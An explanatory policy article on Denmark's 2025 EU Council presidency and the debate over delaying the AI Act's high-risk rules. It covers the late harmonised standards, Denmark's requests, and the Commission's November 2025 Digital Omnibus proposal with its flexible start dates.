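# Denmark's 2025 EU Council presidency and the delay of the AI Act

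## The AI Act's timetable, the late standards and the powers of a Council presidency

Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 July to 31 December 2025. In the Council, ministers from the 27 member states negotiate EU laws and adopt them jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. The presidency rotates every six months, and the country holding it chairs this work. Denmark's term fell in the middle of a dispute over the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The law was already in force, but most of its rules did not yet apply, and companies and several governments, including Denmark's, wanted some of them to start later. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a postponement. The Council and Parliament adopted an amended version in July 2026, half a year after Denmark's presidency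 ended.

The dispute arose because the technical standards that companies expected to use to comply with the AI Act had fallen behind the law's timetable.

### The original dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The original wording of its last article, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, sets a general date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions before and after it. Bans on a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products, followed on 2 August 2025. The general date covered Annex III systems, which count as high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, education or credit scoring. Annex I systems had until 2 August 2027. These are products already covered by other EU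 safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, in which AI is the product itself or a safety part of it.

The high-risk rules are the most demanding part of the law. A provider must find and reduce the risks of its system, control the quality of the data used to develop it, document it, build in automatic logging, give users the information they need and make human oversight possible. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider also needs a quality management system for its organisation. Before the AI system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the requirements. National authorities enforce these rules.

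For general-purpose models the duties are lighter and mostly concern information. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the Code's commitments, under which a provider decides who inside the company oversees systemic risk, owns it, supports and monitors its management, and provides assurance.

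The Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office. It could not fine model providers at first, because the article on those fines did not take effect with the model rules in August 2025. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026.

### Why companies waited for voluntary standards

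A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Experts draft it, national members and the public comment on it in a stage called the enquiry, and the members then normally hold a formal vote. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, after the standard is published, the Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the law and lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, only if it does.

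That listing gives a standard its legal value. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers do not have to use standards, but the Act's requirements can be hard to interpret without them. For example, software for ranking job applicants must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not say what level that is. Without a standard, a firm selling such software has to choose its own measure, defend it, and wait to learn whether an authority agrees. A standard would give the firm a published method to follow, and an authority that objected would have to explain why the method was not enough. Under Article 43, providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems if they have applied harmonised standards in full, but must go to an outside body if there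 are no standards to apply.

This is why companies wanted the standards well before the duty began. By the day it begins, a firm has already designed its product. Lawmakers eventually accepted the point in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk rules. They attributed a "heavier than expected" compliance burden to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

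The late standards were a good reason to act, but postponing the rules was one option among several. The requirements had been public since July 2024, and the preamble to the original Act encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying early. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that it might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late (Kroet, 2025).

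The complaint also fits the high-risk rules much better than the rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not requested any standards for such models. It points their providers to the Code of Practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

### How late the standards were

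The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting. On 23 September 2025 national officials in the Council's working party on telecommunications received a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Its slides contain this timetable:

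| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission's request for standards |
| April 2025 | First deadline |
| Second quarter of 2025 | New request from the Commission |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | First mature drafts ready for public comment |
| August 2026 | New deadline |
| August 2026 | Start of the high-risk rules |
| Third or fourth quarter of 2026 | Projected delivery of the first standards |

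Even if everything went to plan, the first standards would arrive at about the time the high-risk rules began, and quite possibly months later. The projection covers only the first standards and doesn't include the Commission's own review.

The table's date for the standards deadline is doubtful. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which renewed the request, sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later. Parliament's researchers also give August 2025, and add that the standards bodies missed it. The year on the slides may be a mistake, or it may reflect a later understanding with the Commission. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, because the deadline had either already passed when the officials saw the slides or fell in the month when companies would need the finished standards.

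The delay was also already known by then. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays to the Commission in September 2024, and in April 2025 they told Euronews that the work would probably run into 2026, according to an earlier article by Kroet (2025). According to the slides, the standards are late because they are technically complex and the first of their kind. Businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs from more than 20 countries have to agree on them, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. The Commission's request is also broad, covering ten subjects, from risk management and datasets to human oversight and cybersecurity.

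The secretary of JTC 21, Kim Skov Hilding, works at Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, which supplied the slides. A working party under a Danish chair therefore learned from a Danish organisation that the standards would be late. This connection should not be given much weight, because Danish Standards is not a ministry and the slides contain no request for a delay. They contain requests for national standards bodies to send in good comments and support new experts, and an invitation for public authorities to join the national committees that follow the work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, JTC 21 also planned to hold its plenary in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November 2025. The Commission proposed the postponement that same week.

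In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to save time by letting some drafts skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the vote if it does well in the enquiry, and that the committee leaves the comments it has received for the next version. The first edition therefore goes out with known objections unanswered. The two bodies described the measure as exceptional and temporary.

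One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has since completed the whole process. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) records that it went to a formal vote after all. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. If the high-risk rules had started on 2 August 2026 as first planned, companies would have had no listed standard on that day, as some had warned in 2025, and would have waited more than ten weeks for the first.

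That one standard also covers rather little. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties it mainly to Article 17, which is about how a provider runs its organisation. The standards for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself, were still in development in October 2026. In July, according to Danish Standards, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public comment, while those on bias and data quality were with the Commission and had yet to reach that stage. The amended law gives the committee until December 2027, when the Annex III rules start to apply. Openness is now a concern as well as speed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more transparency in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for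 AI*, 2026).

### What a presidency can and cannot do

Suppose a government wants the high-risk rules to start later, and it happens to be chairing the Council. How much does the chair help?

The Council presidency has limited power over EU legislation. Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. The Council can ask it for a proposal, but the Commission can decline. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Council and Parliament must then both adopt the same text. Approval in the Council normally requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Denmark has one vote and a little over 1% of the population, and holding the presidency doesn't increase its voting weight.

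The presidency does control procedure. According to the Council of the EU's website, it plans and chairs most meetings, sets the agenda, suggests compromises and negotiates with Parliament on the Council's behalf. In practice, it decides how soon a file comes up and how much meeting time the file gets. It also poses the questions that ministers debate and drafts the compromise texts that everyone else works from. The IIEA's *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, an explainer from an Irish policy institute, similarly says that a presidency does not determine the EU's political agenda on its own but can influence the pace of negotiations.

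A postponement of the high-risk rules was useful only if it became law before 2 August 2026. If the Council or Parliament took longer, the rules would start on that date even if the standards were not ready. A chair who moved a proposal quickly through its first weeks could therefore help bring about a delay without arguing for one.

According to the Council's website, the presidency must be a neutral "honest broker" and may not favour its own country's preferences. The political scientist Häge (2019) writes in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that the presidency formally only chairs meetings, but that over time the member states have given it procedural powers that its holders could use for their own ends. Showing that a presidency has done so takes evidence about a particular file. In Denmark's case, this means distinguishing what Danish ministers wanted as one government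 among 27 from what Danish officials did as chair.

### What Denmark promised

Each presidency publishes a programme for its six months. In Denmark's, *A strong Europe in a changing world* (Danish EU Presidency, 2025), the government made simpler EU law a central priority and promised to push the Commission's "omnibus" packages, bills that each amend several laws to reduce the burden on business. It put the package on sustainability reporting first, and also singled out a package to create a new category for mid-sized companies and change the EU's data protection law.

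The telecommunications chapter, which covers digital policy, is more guarded. Denmark promised to follow up on the Commission's coming digital simplification package, which it said would focus on cybersecurity and data protection "among other things". It wanted fewer reporting obligations in cybersecurity. It also promised to pay attention to enforcing existing digital rules, mainly to protect children online. The chapter describes artificial intelligence as a technology in which Europe should invest, while another part of the programme treats it as a problem for copyright. The chapter does not mention pausing the AI Act.

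That omission is weak evidence of what the Danish government wanted, because a presidency's programme mostly covers the proposals it expects to receive, and in the summer of 2025 the Commission had not proposed any delay. Denmark would have had little time to deliver on an ambitious promise anyway. Balázs (2025), in *Priority dossiers under the Danish EU Council Presidency*, a briefing for the European Parliament, expected the digital package only in the last quarter of the year, which would leave Denmark time for no more than initial work in the Council before Cyprus took over in January.

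## June to October 2025: calls for a pause, and Denmark's case for one

Governments were already arguing about postponing the AI Act before Denmark took over the presidency. Poland, which held it in the first half of 2025, chaired a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June. It had written a paper for the meeting on simplifying digital law, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). The paper's many ideas included a proposal to "stop the clock", which means postponing the date from which adopted rules apply without changing what they require. The EU had recently done this for sustainability rules. Poland suggested doing the same for technology laws if standards or other compliance tools were not available, and gave the AI Act as an example.

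Officially, Poland was only summarising stakeholders' views, and the stakeholders at its April roundtable were industry associations. But Poland's state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism himself at the meeting, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

The ministers who spoke wanted different things. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, proposed a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. The delay would have covered the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply eight weeks later. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. His German counterpart, Karsten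 Wildberger, was open to later deadlines because the standards were late.

Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules and for a reform of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. heise online's *AI Regulation* says this went much further than the German position. It was also a different kind of demand, because a moratorium on new rules would not have changed the dates of the AI Act, which was already law in June 2025.

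Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". Her answer mattered most because only the Commission could propose a change. She added that the discussion was already doing damage because uncertainty had made companies less willing to engage with the rules.

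The ministers made no decision, and the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025) record only that they "took note" of Poland's information. Kaivola and Simpura (2025) wrote in *Televiestintäneuvosto 6.6.2025*, a report on the meeting for the Finnish authorities, that the countries that spoke did not fully agree on whether a delay would be good. Most countries said nothing about a delay because they had not had time to settle a position at home, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules*. National officials received follow-up questions for a meeting later in June. The question of a pause was therefore still open when Denmark took over the presidency on 1 July.

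### The companies' letter and the Commission's refusal

Two days later, the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter to the Commission, according to Kroet (2025) in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The list kept by the EU AI Champions Initiative, the business group behind the letter, has since grown to 58 names, a few of them from trade associations. It includes Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, TotalEnergies and the sugar producer Südzucker. Most of these companies would mainly use AI or build it into their products, but Mistral and Black Forest Labs, also on the list, develop their own models.

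The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the general-purpose rules due in August 2025. They wanted to give companies time to implement the rules properly, which is the argument based on late standards, and to allow "further simplification of the new rules". The second purpose makes the request more ambitious. If lawmakers are going to use a pause to rewrite the requirements, a company has good reason to stop preparing for the existing ones, even if it already knows how to meet them.

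On 4 July the Commission rejected calls for a pause. IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, and pointed to the deadlines set in law. Another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the simplification package due later in the year. Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) cited a Politico report that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, and that the state of the standards would influence the decision. The rules about to start would go ahead, but the Commission had left itself more room on those due a year later.

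On 9 July, 52 organisations, experts and academics opposed to a delay answered with their own letter. According to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), they saw no credible evidence that weakening the rules was necessary or would work, and they wanted a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. The signatories included the digital rights network EDRi, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe). It was fair to ask the company heads for evidence, since their letter contains no estimate of what compliance would cost or how much a two-year delay would save.

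### Why the general-purpose rules began on time

The duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, as planned, because the date was in the Act, the Commission had no power to suspend it by announcement, and nobody with the right to propose an amendment had done so. The company heads published their letter 30 days before the deadline, and the Council and Parliament would both have had to agree to even a short amendment in that time. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that changing a date would be quicker than a substantial revision but would still have to go through the legislative process.

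The companies' practical complaint also weakened in July. They had objected that the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to these duties, was missing. It had been due in May, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July. On 18 July the Commission published guidelines on points such as who counts as a provider. King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's client note, describes how 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of such models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models could pose systemic risks.

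Three weeks was a short time to study a code of this kind, and companies that had waited for it were right to feel pressed. Their legal duties would apply from 2 August, but little would happen to them that day if they were not ready. Enforcement was to begin a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market. Regnier referred to these dates when he told Kroet that officials were considering putting the code into practice at the end of 2025.

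### What Denmark asked for

Denmark's government had been open to delaying the Act since at least the spring. In April an independent member of the Danish parliament asked Stage Olsen whether she would discuss a pause with her EU colleagues. In her reply of 9 May, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Jeppe Søe (UFG) stillet den 4. april 2025* (Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2025), she said she supported the Act's principles and overall structure, but was open to postponing its dates if the standards were not ready in time.

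The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, an undated paper written after 29 April 2025, is firmer. The Commission was preparing a strategy to get more businesses and public bodies to use AI, and Denmark's first recommendation for it includes the words "stop the clock". The ministry wanted the high-risk duties to start later unless the standards were finished and approved in good time. It argued that the Act was meant to give companies time to adapt, and that the delay to the standards was reducing that time. The ministry did not ask in this paper to postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

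On 15 July Stage Olsen presented the presidency's priorities to the European Parliament's internal market committee. She supported postponing parts of the Act to give businesses, especially smaller ones, more time to comply (European Parliament, 2025, *Danish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities*). This was Denmark's position, since the Council had not adopted one, but she stated it while representing the presidency. In an interview that week for *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister* (Kroet, 2025), she said there were "no sacred cows" in EU digital law and denied that American pressure was behind the wish to review the Act. She said Europe had to simplify its rules for its own sake, though it also had to keep up with the United States.

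Denmark set out its demands in full in October. From 16 September to 14 October the Commission held a public consultation on its planned simplification package, and on the last day the Danish Government (2025) sent in a long response on data, cookies, AI and electronic identification. The AI part contains seven requests:

| Subject | What Denmark asked for |
|---|---|
| High-risk deadlines (Article 113) | An extension of at least one year |
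| Small and medium-sized firms (Articles 11 and 63) | Technical documentation only on request, and the exemption for the smallest firms extended to all of them and to start-ups |
| Overlap with other laws (Articles 3 and 27) | No more self-assessment by companies of effects on fundamental rights; a narrower definition of "serious incident"; guidance on combining the various impact assessments |
| Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI under supervision | Flexible rules for the authorities that run them |
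| AI literacy (Article 4) | Non-binding guidance in place of a duty |
| "Vulnerable groups" (Article 9) | Guidance on what the term means |
| Registration of high-risk systems (Article 49) | No registration, or registration of essential information only |

None of the seven covers the duties of general-purpose model providers. So Denmark was asking for much less than the company heads, who wanted a two-year pause on both sets of rules.

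MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025) described the first request as a one-year pause, but Denmark's response asked for "at least" a year and gave no maximum. Denmark had also dropped the condition it attached in the spring. By October nobody expected the standards on time, so it simply asked for a later date. An extra year would have moved the start for Annex III systems to August 2027. On the projection that national officials had seen in September, companies would then have had the first standards for roughly seven to thirteen months before the rules applied. The Danish government argued that this would still keep "constructive pressure" on the standards bodies. The argument makes sense for a fixed new date, but it would be harder to sustain if "at least" led to repeated extensions.

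The delay to the standards supports only that first request. Most of the others would change what the law requires, and Denmark could have made them even if every standard had arrived on schedule. Under Article 27, for example, certain organisations must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights, including whom it might harm, before they start using it. Denmark wanted to free companies from this duty because it overlaps with the GDPR and small firms often lack the expertise. National bodies that protect fundamental rights would monitor companies instead. This may well be cheaper, but it would replace a check before the system is in use with supervision afterwards.

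The case for lighter duties on small firms is also weaker than it looks. The government reasoned that small firms' systems are unlikely to spread as widely and so are unlikely to pose as much risk. Yet a start-up with ten employees can sell hiring software to a very large employer, and an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is harmed as much as if a large firm had made it.

### The meetings Denmark chaired

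As chair, Denmark wrote a discussion note for the telecommunications working party's meeting of 23 September. One of its questions to governments was whether the delay to the Act and its standards could justify a "pause", according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The Austrian Parliament's register entry for the note, *Discussion note on implementation of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2025), gives its creation date as 12 September, four days before the Commission opened its consultation.

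The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2025) lists three speakers, to be followed by a discussion among the member states: the Danish standards organisation, the Commission's AI Office and the chair of the AI Board, in which member states coordinate their work on the Act. None is from industry or civil society. The Austrian Parliament's register also has three sets of slides from the meeting: one about the standards, one giving a general update, and one, presented by the presidency, giving the perspective of the Danish Agency for Digital Government. Two of the three sets therefore came from Danish bodies.

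This is fairly weak evidence that Denmark used the chair to advance a subject it cared about. Poland had raised the same question in June, the delay was real, and a chair would have had trouble discussing the Act's implementation without mentioning it. Denmark also did not get the answer it wanted. Agence Europe reported that the member states remained divided.

The Commission still sounded unwilling. On 22 September a senior Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the EU's simplification agenda, had called for a pause the week before. Volman's answer did not strictly rule out what Denmark wanted, because Denmark was not asking for an overall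 moratorium.

On 10 October the EU's digital ministers met in Denmark to discuss technological sovereignty and simplification. Stage Olsen gave two interviews that day. She told Brandstätter (2025), in *GDPR, AI Act top priorities for Danish minister in EU simplification push*, that the coming package should make the GDPR and the AI Act more coherent and easier to apply across member states. In the other interview, she defended the pause to Agence Europe. Stieffatre's resulting article, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, lists the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters alongside Denmark.

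Those five countries have less than a tenth of the EU's population. Adding Germany and Poland, whose representatives had spoken favourably in June, brings the total to seven countries and about a third of the population. A law needs the support of 15 countries with 65% of the population. The list was probably incomplete, and many governments had yet to commit themselves, but in mid-October Denmark could not show that it had a majority.

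### Whether a pause would help

Stage Olsen argued that companies lacked the right standards and guidelines, and "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Taken literally, this is too strong, because the standards are voluntary. She was more convincing when she added that "it's our fault if we're not ready". The EU had promised companies tools and time to use them, then failed to deliver the tools, so it is hard to see why companies alone should bear the consequences.

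Virkkunen did not dispute in June that the standards were missing, but she worried about how talk of a delay would affect companies. A firm that expects a postponement has a reason to put off its preparations, and if the postponement never comes, it will be further behind than if nobody had mentioned one. This is plausible, though neither Andrews nor Kaivola and Simpura report that she gave any figures. It is also a stronger argument against a long debate than against a delay, because a quick decision either way would have ended the uncertainty. The Commission instead kept the possibility open in June, refused a pause in July, ruled out only an "overall" one in September and proposed a postponement in November.

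On 22 September, CDT Europe held a roundtable in Brussels with NGOs, regulators and several member states. In its report, which Stieffatre summarises, it called the stop-the-clock debate a "vicious circle" that can lead member states to delay appointing their national authorities. The Act cannot work without these authorities, so their absence becomes a further reason to postpone it. The next day, 31 civil society organisations made much the same complaint in a letter to Virkkunen. They said that governments were already late in setting up their authorities and that talk of a pause would "fuel hesitation", in the words of MLex's *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025).

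CDT Europe had signed the July letter against any delay, so it was not a neutral observer. The preamble of the law that eventually postponed the high-risk rules nevertheless supports half of its argument, because it gives the slow appointment of authorities as one of the reasons for the delay. The other half, that governments were slow because they expected a pause, is harder to establish. Governments are often late in carrying out EU law, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

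Some people who accepted that the timetable was too short still disliked the idea of a pause. Zenner told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines left too little time. But Zenner thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara considered a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would make the law lose momentum, IAPP reported. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, pointed to a precedent for lenient enforcement. When EU court rulings suddenly upset the rules on sending personal data abroad, data protection authorities gave companies some time to adjust. Authorities could have treated the AI Act the same way without changing the law, but companies would then have had to rely on the goodwill of regulators in up to 27 countries.

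At CDT Europe's roundtable, the governments that favoured suspending the high-risk duties wanted the suspension to be "limited and targeted". Denmark's request was targeted, since it did not cover the general-purpose rules. It was unclear whether the delay would also be limited, because "at least a year" set no maximum.

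## November and December 2025: the Commission's proposal and the Council's first work on it

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, four and a half months after its spokesperson had ruled out any pause. This was only partly a reversal, because in July the Commission had also left some room to delay those rules. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would postpone only the high-risk rules, apart from a short grace period for marking AI-generated content.

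### Why the Commission changed course

The late standards are the best-documented reason for the proposal. The standards bodies had missed their August deadline, and many member states had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the proposal, cites both failures as reasons to act. Neither deadline had passed when the Commission refused a pause in July.

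The Commission also had complaints from companies and tried to estimate the costs involved. It surveyed firms that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. From these it estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost 34% more without standards, or €68–204 million a year across the EU. The percentage is shaky. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, 27% expected a rise of 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. Taking the middle of each range, using 80% for the top group, and counting everyone who gave no figure as expecting no rise gives an average of 34%. Without those respondents, the average would be about 57%. Either way, the estimate for the whole EU is based on a few dozen companies that had an interest in the result.

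Governments had asked for changes too. The Commission mentions discussions with them in Council working parties in June and September, but does not name the countries that wanted a delay. France and Germany backed the simplification plan shortly before its publication, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. On 23 October the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, had called on the Commission to "swiftly bring forward further ambitious simplification packages", including on digital matters. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials, quotes this call on its opening slide. The call gave the package political backing, but it cannot have been the origin of the delay, because the Commission had opened its consultation on the package in September and the quoted passage does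 not mention the AI Act.

Pressure from industry is also well documented. The company heads had published their letter in July, and DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led industry's calls for a simpler AI Act since early 2025. The Commission did not give American pressure as a reason, and Stage Olsen had already denied that it was one. Officials would be unlikely to acknowledge such pressure, so this does not rule it out, but anyone who names it as a cause needs other evidence.

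### Denmark's requests and the proposal

Denmark had asked in October for a delay of at least a year and for six other changes. The Commission's proposal resembles that list in several places:

| Denmark's request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| High-risk rules at least one year later | Up to 16 months later for Annex III systems and up to 12 for Annex I systems |
| Exemption for the smallest firms extended to all small and medium-sized ones | The same extension |
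| Guidance in place of the AI literacy duty | No binding duty on companies; governments and the Commission encourage training |
| No registration of high-risk systems, or essential information only | No registration for systems that providers have found not to be high-risk; the others still register |
| No self-assessment by companies of effects on fundamental rights | Duty kept, with guidelines and a template to follow |
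| Narrower definition of "serious incident" | Definition kept, with guidance to follow |

The first three rows are not enough to show that Denmark influenced the Commission. Denmark had sent the Commission its views, and as chair it had put the question of a pause to the September working party that the Commission lists among its consultations. But businesses had made similar complaints about standards, AI literacy and registration, and Denmark's October paper was one of 513 responses to the consultation and arrived only five weeks before the proposal. The Commission also did not follow Denmark on fundamental rights assessments, arguably the largest change on Denmark's list. Denmark may have helped to make a delay respectable, but that is an inference, since the Commission did not single Denmark out in its stated reasons.

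### How the flexible date would have worked

The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to whether companies had adequate support for complying with them, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Once it judged the support adequate, it would adopt a decision confirming this. The Annex III rules would apply six months after the decision and the Annex I rules twelve months after it.

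The plan also set backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, in case the Commission adopted its decision too late or not at all. Each set of rules would start to apply on its backstop date or at the end of its transition period, whichever came first.

Suppose the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 October 2026. A firm selling hiring software, which is an Annex III system, would have had to comply from 1 April 2027. That is eight months after the original date and eight months before the backstop. A manufacturer of lifts with an AI safety component, an Annex I system, would have had until 1 October 2027, two months after the original date. Other decision dates give other results:

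| Date of the decision | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision could have brought forward the rules for Annex III systems only if it came before 2 June 2027, because six months from that day is 2 December 2027, the backstop date. For Annex I systems the equivalent date was 2 August 2027, so a decision in June or July of that year could still have brought their rules forward.

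The postponement would also have covered the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems, so no system would legally have been high-risk until that part took effect. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), its answers to questions from member states, the European Commission acknowledged that other articles that depend on the definition would formally apply but have no practical effect. One of them is Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems.

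The delay could have become an exemption for some products. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the proposal, this cut-off would move with the starting date, and a provider that had sold a single unit in time could keep selling the same model. A company could therefore have launched a hiring system in November 2027 and never had to meet the requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities still had to comply by 2 August 2030. Software often changes, so many providers would eventually have lost this protection, but it gave them a reason to launch before the cut-off and postpone major design changes.

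### Could companies plan around it?

Member states asked the Commission why it did not just move the dates. The Commission answered on 15 December that the original timetable had not matched the time needed to prepare, and that its mechanism would tie the start of the rules to tools that offer legal certainty. It said the backstop dates would make the timing predictable, and promised to keep companies informed of progress on standards and guidelines.

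The backstops, however, set only the latest date on which the rules could start. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the result as a "moving target". The hiring software firm could prepare for an early decision and lose most of the benefit of the delay, or prepare for December 2027 and risk getting only six months' notice. The Irish law firm William Fry pointed out in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) that nobody could know when the decision would come, and advised companies to keep preparing. The proposal also did not define "adequate", so the Commission could have waited for every standard or decided that a few standards and its own guidelines were enough.

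Compared with a plain postponement to December 2027, the mechanism could only make the rules start earlier. It gave companies no extra protection if the standards were still missing on the backstop date. The people the Act is meant to protect, such as job applicants, might have had their safeguards months sooner, while companies faced uncertainty about when the rules would start. That trade is defensible, but it is hard to present as legal certainty for business.

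The Commission was also asked what would happen if the standards were not ready by December 2027. It replied that guidelines would fill the gap and that standards are voluntary anyway. Opponents of the delay could have used the same argument for keeping the August 2026 date. The Commission's best reply would be that its guidelines were not ready either, which is true but means the Commission was partly to blame for the delay.

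### The other changes

The Commission also proposed changes to the content of the Act. Since February 2025, the Act had required providers and users of AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Commission considered this duty too vague for a rule that could lead to fines, and wanted to replace it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. Staff who oversee high-risk systems would still need proper training. The Commission expected this change to save up to €223 million a year, more than its highest estimate of the savings from the delay. It calculated this figure by assuming that each of 222,750 companies spends €1,000 a year because of the duty, but admitted that average training costs are difficult to estimate.

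Providers had to enter a system in a public EU database if it was used in an Annex III area but they considered it not to be high-risk, for instance because it did only preparatory work. The Commission wanted to drop that requirement, though providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. By its own estimate, this would save €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU. That is a very small saving for the loss of a public list of systems that providers have themselves exempted. The Commission pointed out that authorities can overrule a wrong exemption and that anyone can complain, but people are less likely to complain about a system they have never heard of. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asked for the registration requirement to stay.

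Under the proposal, the AI Office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with ChatGPT as the Commission's example, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would still supervise systems related to Annex I products. The Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time staff for this work, compared with 117 if the member states did it separately. The proposal would also let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that had been reserved for the smallest ones. Somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies would get some of the advantages that small and medium-sized firms already had, including simpler documentation and lower limits on fines.

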